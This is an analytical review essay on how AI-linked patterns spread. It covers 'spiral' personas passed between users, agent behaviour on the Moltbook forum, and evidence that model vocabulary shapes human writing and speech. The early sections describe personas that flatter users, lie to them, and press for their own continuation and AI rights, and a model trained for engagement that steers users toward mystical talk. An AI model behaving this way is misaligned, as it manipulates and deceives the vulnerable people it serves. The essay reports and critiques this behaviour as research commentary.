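On this view, a persona's sincerity is weak evidence about whether the pattern is harmful. If a persona really wants friendship and is distressed when a chat ends, its distress gives the user a strong reason to publish its spore, so patterns that produce distressed personas may spread further than others. Douglas therefore warns against judging the pattern by how nice a persona is. His correction also removes much of Lopez's reason for calling the persona an agent, but it does not show that the pattern is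 an agent.

Douglas then asks what biologists would predict. Parasites that need a long relationship with their host tend to do less harm, because a host that dies or collapses stops passing them on. Parasites that spread quickly, or survive outside the host, can do more harm and still spread. Suppose one persona's user stays well and posts for 50 weeks, winning a convert every 25 weeks, for a total of two. Another persona's user breaks down after five weeks but attracts enough attention to win a convert every two weeks, for an average of 2.5. The more harmful pattern would then spread faster. If the second user attracted less attention and won a convert only every five weeks, the total would be one, and the less harmful pattern would spread more.

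Douglas made four predictions from this reasoning:

- Within about a year, distinct strains should appear, each suited to one way of spreading. Some would maintain long private relationships, for example, while others would burn through their users quickly.
- Features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish to continue after the chat and calls for AI rights, should persist. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be more likely to change.
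- If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones should replace them within months.
- Harm should divide into two groups, with many nearly harmless cases, some severe ones and fewer in between.

Douglas thought the prediction about strains was the easiest to refute. If the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and if individual personas spread in several ways at once, that would be evidence against using parasitology at all. Lopez had already reported something like the second result. The projects she saw often combined seeds, spores, forums and manifestos, so the same pair was using several routes of transmission. Douglas could reply that her cases were only a few months old and that specialisation takes time.

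A commenter on Douglas's post suggests that there may have been too few cases for strains to develop, and says, without giving a source, that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Douglas had allowed that differentiation would take longer if the personas stayed rare, but he said that parasitology would then be a poor guide to what happens next. If the commenter is right, his prediction about subtler replacements also did badly, because withdrawing the model suppressed the personas very effectively. His prediction about harm is harder to score, since nobody reports the mildest cases. The experiments on mind viruses don't support his expectation that the style would drift, because models in 2026 still used much of the same vocabulary.

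Douglas also listed reasons why the comparison might fail. Patterns of text can mix more freely than genes, models disappear after months, and developers can change the environment at any time. An AI system might also work out how to spread a pattern rather than find a way by chance. In that case agency would be involved again, but it would belong to whatever worked out the method.

### Kindness, flattery and training

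The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had described the texts in detail but said little about why people spread them. He argued that if users believe the personas are sentient beings in trouble, posting on their behalf is an attempt to help, which may be misguided but can be explained without treating the personas as parasites. He compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that includes believers gathering in large buildings and repeating certain words but omits what they believe.

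Another commenter preferred an account that leaves the beliefs out, because personas that claim to be sentient will spread whether or not the claim is true. nostalgebraist replied that this is itself a claim about psychology. He argued that the personas spread because people who believe the claim choose to act on it, and that nobody could predict which persona would spread without knowing what motivates people. Similarly, including *h* in the growth model does not explain why *h* is high.

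Lopez answered that the users' motives don't affect whether the personas are parasites. She wrote that an ant infected with the fungus *Cordyceps* might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thinks many users acted partly because the AI had made them feel important. Other commenters, one of whom had known people with delusions of grandeur, thought the AI more likely reinforced a feeling the users already had.

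The ant comparison has the same weakness as comparing the end of the witch trials to immunity to a disease. Lopez reports that users most often recovered when the AI told too blatant a lie, which gave them a reason to stop believing it.

Another explanation is that the spirals result from how developers trained the model. The commenter who described the end of GPT-4o argued that spiritual-sounding nonsense is common in training text and that some people find it extremely engaging. A model trained to keep people talking, or to win their approval, would learn to produce it whenever a conversation moved in that direction, and might also learn to steer suitable users that way. On this account, the spirals are a learned behavior of one model, and the seeds and spores only make the conversations more exciting.

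This explains why so many cases began with GPT-4o and why they increased so soon after an update. It less easily explains why other models could continue a persona, or why seeds often worked on ChatGPT 5. The two findings are compatible if GPT-4o was unusually likely to start such conversations and most models would continue them when asked. Posting declined after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI brought the model back a few days later after users protested, and Lopez still found some new cases.

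The spiral personas do not meet the standard for a parasitic idea that came out of the debate on memes. Versions differed, but Lopez has no evidence that the more contagious ones displaced the rest. The pairs also planned the seeds, writing and testing them to produce more personas.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook works like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post. People run the agents on their own computers with free software called OpenClaw and give each a file describing its personality. Within days of its launch, agents claimed to be conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity and announced a religion called Crustafarianism, whose symbols were shellfish and moulting. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

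The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the open database to post as any agent. A striking post could therefore have come from a model, a person who told a model what to write, or a person pretending to be a model.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these by timing. OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals, which Ning Li gives as four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent that people leave alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured the regularity of each agent by

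variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours has the same average gap but scores over 1.5. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents met Li's minimum of five posts. Of these, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had made headlines, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted at irregular intervals, and the first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the middle range.

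That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters. If each of those four had an independent 15.3 percent chance of being autonomous, none would be autonomous about half the time. The first agent to mention a subject also may not have made it popular.

Irregular timing may not be a sign that a human is prompting an agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of the study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automatic. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. These agents worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, which gives a high score on a measure of irregularity like Li's. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only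 posts, so their results don't directly contradict Li's, but they do show that a program can act irregularly without anyone prompting it.

Li had no agents whose true status was known, so the main check relied on an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline on January 31 after the security breach, and when it returned on February 3, owners had to log every agent in again. Li argues that agents with human operators came back first, because 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This is weak evidence because the paper contradicts itself. Elsewhere it says that the regular agents resumed before those with human operators, and it gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although its own start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

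Agents often wrote fondly about "my human", a subject with a clear origin, since Moltbook's instructions had suggested that they share something they had "helped your human with today". For the other five subjects, Li gives good reason to doubt that the agents came up with them unprompted, but doesn't show that people came up with them. Li thinks the announcement of Crustafarianism, which offered 63 seats for prophets, reads like a human joke, but language models can write jokes of that kind too.

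Posting times can also reveal only one kind of human influence. An agent that posts unsupervised every four hours may still be following a personality file in which its owner told it to found a religion.

### Norms without much learning

Researchers who studied how the agents affected one another reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that agents developed and defended norms. The researchers grouped the posts in 189 communities by similar content, then had a language model judge whether the most typical posts in each group followed a clear convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did.

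In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts made to claim a digital token. These made up 96 percent of all posts on one day. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities unrelated to tokens. Of these, 305 were complaints, some of them in communities that the flood had not reached.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no sign that agents learned from one another. In one test, they divided each agent's posts into blocks and identified the posts in each block that other agents had scored highest and lowest. They then checked whether the next block moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores. The results were nearly the same, so the scores seemed to have no effect on what agents wrote about.

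In a comparison of what agents posted before and after commenting on another agent's post, their later posts were no more like the one they had commented on than chance would produce. Agents changed little over time, and the most active changed least.

Both sets of findings could be correct, because Feng and colleagues looked for similarity within a community, while Li, Li and Zhou looked for change within an agent. Agents in a community may have been similar before they joined it. They could also share a style because they run on the same models or have similar instructions. Some of the conventions that Feng and colleagues counted were posts for claiming tokens, which must contain the same line of code to work.

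The complaints are better evidence of something like a norm, since the agents are objecting to what others do. But a model could have learned to complain about spam from human forums before it ever posted on Moltbook. To show that the agents enforced a norm, researchers would need to find that the offenders, or agents that read the complaints, behaved differently afterwards.

Feng and colleagues also say that agents respond strongly to upvotes, because popular agents wrote more posts after their greatest success than before it. Among the agents with the highest total scores, about 60 percent of posts came afterwards. The figure fell to about 35 percent towards the middle of the ranking, so many agents wrote less after their success than before. Continued posting may also explain the high scores, since it gives an agent more chances to collect votes.

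Feng and colleagues also found that 71 percent of agents, after their most popular post, wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions. But agents drifted away from those descriptions over time anyway, and Feng and colleagues, unlike Li, Li and Zhou, did not report a comparison with shuffled votes. The drift may therefore have little to do with popularity.

### What the instructions explain

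Zerhoudi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of where the agents' behaviour came from. OpenClaw agents regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook and carry it out. The researchers used 41 archived copies of the site to identify six changes to its instructions, then looked at what the agents did next. Firm limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved.

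The agents' instructions explain why they rarely held conversations. Of the agents that started a thread, 91.4 percent never returned to comment in it, and in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. A person who posts a question usually wants to know the answer, but an agent that posts because its instructions list posting as a task has finished once the post is up. When someone altered the instructions, the agents' behaviour changed accordingly, although other things may have changed on the same days.

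In aggregate, the same agents can look like a human crowd. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. As on human forums, a few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted hardly any, and new comments on a post became rarer roughly in proportion to its age. But a Moltbook thread with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many.

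De Marzo and colleagues think the similarities arise because agents follow majorities and prefer popular content. The site's design could also contribute. If a feed puts new and popular posts at the top, readers of any kind will mostly comment on those. We therefore can't infer from steady patterns in a crowd whether its members resemble people.

The number of active agents also fell by more than 90% after peaking at about 124,000 a week during the launch. This is easier to explain if the agents depended on their owners' interest than if they had found their own reason to stay.

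Agents on Moltbook may have influenced one another only weakly because they never saw how their earlier posts were received and so could not adjust to the response. Agents in the naming game had a record of recent rounds and a reward for matching, while Moltbook agents, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, kept no lasting memory between sessions and had no comparable reward. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some agents a record of the votes and replies their posts received, giving similar agents none, and comparing what each group posts over the following weeks.

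## Measurements of language-model influence on human speech and writing

Far more people ask a chatbot to improve an email or a report than post on behalf of a mystical persona. If models have verbal habits, this ordinary use could spread them much further than any manifesto. Researchers have looked for these habits by counting words, first in scientific papers and then in speech.

### Words that became too common

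Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method that researchers had used to estimate deaths during the Covid pandemic. Those researchers compared the number of people who died with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues did the same with words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. To find how common a word should have been in 2024, they continued its trend from before ChatGPT:

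expected share = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they kept its 2022 share, which made any later excess look smaller.

Suppose that a word appeared in 10 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 11 percent in 2022. If that trend continued, its share in 2024 would be 13 percent. If its actual share was 18 percent, the excess is 5 percentage points, and if models caused all of it, they helped with at least 5 percent of abstracts. The true figure is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 5.2 points for the word "potential". They then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points and a separate list of ten common words gave 13.4, so they concluded that models had helped with at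 least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024.

New subjects also make words more common, as Covid did with "pandemic". But nearly all the words that rose during the pandemic described what papers were about, while nearly all those that rose in 2024 were stylistic, such as "crucial" and "showcasing". *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) applied a similar calculation to "red", "blue" and "yellow", which models have no obvious reason to prefer. The excess was only 0.6 percent of papers, so the larger increases are unlikely to come from a general change in how databases record text.

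Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the lower bound. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, when its earlier trend implied 33 percent. The simple method gives a bound of 17 percent. But some of the abstracts that models edited would have contained "these" anyway. If models helped with a share β of abstracts and put "these" in every one, its total share would be

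0.33 × (1 − β) + β.

This equals 0.50 when β is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25 percent. If models used the word less consistently, they must have helped with even more abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues examined many words in the full text of papers and estimated that 89 percent of papers in December 2025 showed signs of a model's help. That figure includes papers in which a model edited only a few paragraphs, so it does not mean that models wrote 89 percent of the text.

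The estimate also depends heavily on how people would have written without models. Suppose that 84 percent of papers would have contained a word from the list and 95 percent now do. The method then estimates the share at 11 ÷ 16, or 69 percent. If researchers had picked up the words themselves, so that 90 percent of unaided papers would contain one, the answer would be 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent. In tests on simulated papers, Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but they assumed that human writing stayed the same. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a related objection, that change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how widely people use models.

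Kobak and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish text a model edited from text by someone who had adopted words the model often uses. They suspect that the second effect is much smaller and slower. This uncertainty matters more to the question of cultural influence than the exact percentage does, because only the second effect would show that a model had changed how people write on their own.

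### From edited text to unscripted speech

Conversation is better evidence than writing that people have learned words from a language model, because writers can paste in words without learning them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore searched recordings of speech for words characteristic of ChatGPT. They identified these words by having OpenAI's models edit human texts and recording which words became more common. They found the same pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but many speakers at such events read from notes. In a revised version with recordings up to April 2026, they concentrated on podcasts, using software to exclude monologues and scripted programmes, which left 824,634 episodes.

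A word might have become more popular even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT neither overused nor underused. They weighted these words so that their combined use before November 2022 closely matched that of the word being studied. They left out close synonyms, since ChatGPT might have affected those too.

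Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than its comparison level (margin of error 22 to 63 percent). The difference was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, 9 percent in a sample from all categories, and slightly negative in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and 8 less common (2 clearly). When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, these words showed almost no change.

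This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, but it doesn't show that the speakers learned the words from a chatbot. They may have read them in articles that other people had edited with a chatbot, or heard them from other speakers. An experiment with 496 people tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

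Each person saw a randomly chosen synonym, so the influence must have run from the chatbot to the person. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so people may learn words from a machine in the same way they learn them from each other. But one company's model is unusual in that it can repeat the same word preferences to millions of people.

None of this shows that ChatGPT intended to spread "delve", or that the word had aims of its own. In the experiment, the chatbot said "mug" because the researchers had told it to. In the podcasts, "delve" became less common after mid-2024, eventually falling 15 percent below its comparison level in science and technology and 35 percent below it in the sample from all categories. By then, news reports and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had stopped favouring it.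 Less exposure could explain a return to normal, but a fall below normal suggests that people were avoiding the word. The newer models also removed "delve" from text they edited, which might have contributed, but other words that ChatGPT disfavoured did not become rarer in speech. Speakers apparently avoided "delve" once it began to give the wrong impression, while "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed popular.

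### Whether people write and think more alike

If many people take words and ideas from the same few models, their writing may become more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarises three controlled studies that found this effect. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions produced less varied essays as a group. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to think of ideas felt more productive, but their ideas as a group became more similar.

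A model's effect on writing also depends on how people use it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study in which essays that models wrote formed a tight cluster on a map of meanings, apart from all the human essays. People who used the model only to look things up wrote essays about as varied as those of people who had no model. Maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Another result, which doesn't depend on the map, is that models often changed an essay's conclusion even when the researchers asked them to correct only the grammar. A writer who accepts such an edit without reading it closely may publish an opinion she doesn't hold.

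Outside experiments, some of the best evidence comes from scientists who write in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues compared papers from countries where most people speak English natively with papers from other countries. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from the English-speaking countries and 79 percent of the others contained at least one of the words that models favour. By 2025, the figures were 96 and 95 percent. This probably exaggerates the convergence, because any two groups that approach 100 percent will look similar on this measure, however differently they write. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring traces of an author's native language. These traces were weaker in recent papers, and weaker still when the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract. Real authors use different models and seldom have them rewrite everything, so the result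 for rewritten abstracts is an upper bound on the current effect.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models mathematically how repeated use could produce such convergence. In a simple version, each writer moves a tenth of the way towards the same AI model's style every time they use it. The difference between two writers then shrinks by 10 percent with each use, leaving about 35 percent of the original difference after ten. If each writer has a personalised model that stays close to their own style, they need not converge at all.

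There is less evidence that people's opinions are converging. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies in which models mostly gave mainstream opinions and underestimated how much the members of a group disagree. The three researchers worry that people will absorb these opinions through repeated use. But much of this research measures what models write, and a person can read a conventional answer and reject it. A narrower vocabulary would not show that opinions had narrowed, either. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026), which tracks how quickly words enter and leave lists of the most common ones, notes that aggregate word counts can't show what individual writers are doing. A better test would measure people's opinions before and after months of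 using a model, and compare the changes with those in similar people who had not used one.

### Pairs of people and models as a unit of selection

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) see growing similarity in language as a possible sign of a larger change. Until recently, they say, memes could persist only in human minds and institutions, so the memes that spread had to suit people to some extent. Language models can now easily copy and recombine memes, including ones that serve no human interest. Over a long time, they suggest, natural selection might act on pairs of a person and an AI system, much as it came to act on whole animals instead of their individual cells.

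Solé and colleagues call this only a possibility. In earlier such transitions, the parts came to reproduce together and evolved ways to limit conflict among themselves, and they say nothing guarantees this for people and AI systems. Selection could also act on pairs only if some kinds of pair produced more pairs like themselves than others did. The "dyads" of users and spiral personas, which published prompts so that others could form similar pairs, come closest to meeting this condition, but nobody has shown that the more successful kinds replaced the rest.

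Solé and colleagues outline a mathematical model, but it follows memes instead of pairs. Leaving aside changes from one meme into another, a meme with share *x* of all the memes in circulation grows at the rate

*x* × (its fitness − average fitness).

Here "fitness" means how readily the meme spreads. In the model, people and AI systems are only places where memes persist, and people forget them faster. The model could therefore describe the spread of "delve" even if no pair reproduced. Increasing similarity would also give selection among pairs less variation to act on.

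Solé and colleagues, like Barandiaran and colleagues, tie agency to self-maintenance, and they propose measuring it by how much a system's choices affect its survival. A spreading word would not count as an agent under this definition because it makes no choices. They also rate current AI systems low in agency, since a program usually continues to exist whatever it does.

### Whether AI could replace people in making culture

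Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, is more worried about people losing their part in culture. AI systems could produce most stories and music, choose which ones reach people, and replace the friends and teachers who help people work out what they value. In what Sahoo calls "memetic capture," AI systems gradually take over these roles until culture no longer responds mainly to what people want, and people can no longer tell that this has happened.

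Sahoo's example is Sydney, the volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and people could later get other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo concludes that AI training, not people, spread the persona. But people elicited the persona, published the conversations and prompted the later models, so people and models spread it together.

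Word counts can't show that AI is replacing people, because a scientist who has a model polish her paper still chooses what to study and whether to accept the edits. Sahoo proposes more relevant measures, including how much of their attention people give to work made by other people and how much of their social time they spend with one another. A steady fall in both would be much stronger evidence of replacement than a rise in the number of papers containing "crucial".

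One reply is that people choose to use these tools, often for good reasons. Many researchers use them to translate or correct their English, which may give them a fairer chance of publication. Earlier technologies changed language too. The telephone and radio introduced new words, and early broadcasting, like a popular chatbot, let a few sources reach a very large audience. Sahoo answers that printing presses and recommendation algorithms amplified what people made, whereas AI can make culture without people. That difference is real, but studies of vocabulary have so far mostly measured people using AI to help with their own work.

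Choosing a tool also does not mean choosing all its effects. The participants who began to say "mug" had agreed to play a game, not to change their vocabulary. In Doshi and Hauser's study, each writer had a good reason to use the model's ideas, but nobody had chosen to make the stories more alike.

Sahoo acknowledges that a community might knowingly choose a culture in which AI has a large part, but argues that culture shapes the preferences behind such choices. This is true, but it was equally true when those preferences came from parents, priests and broadcasters. It is more useful to ask whether people can still notice an influence and change their minds about it, as many apparently did with "delve". That may be much harder when the influence is less conspicuous than that word and nobody has learned to recognise it.
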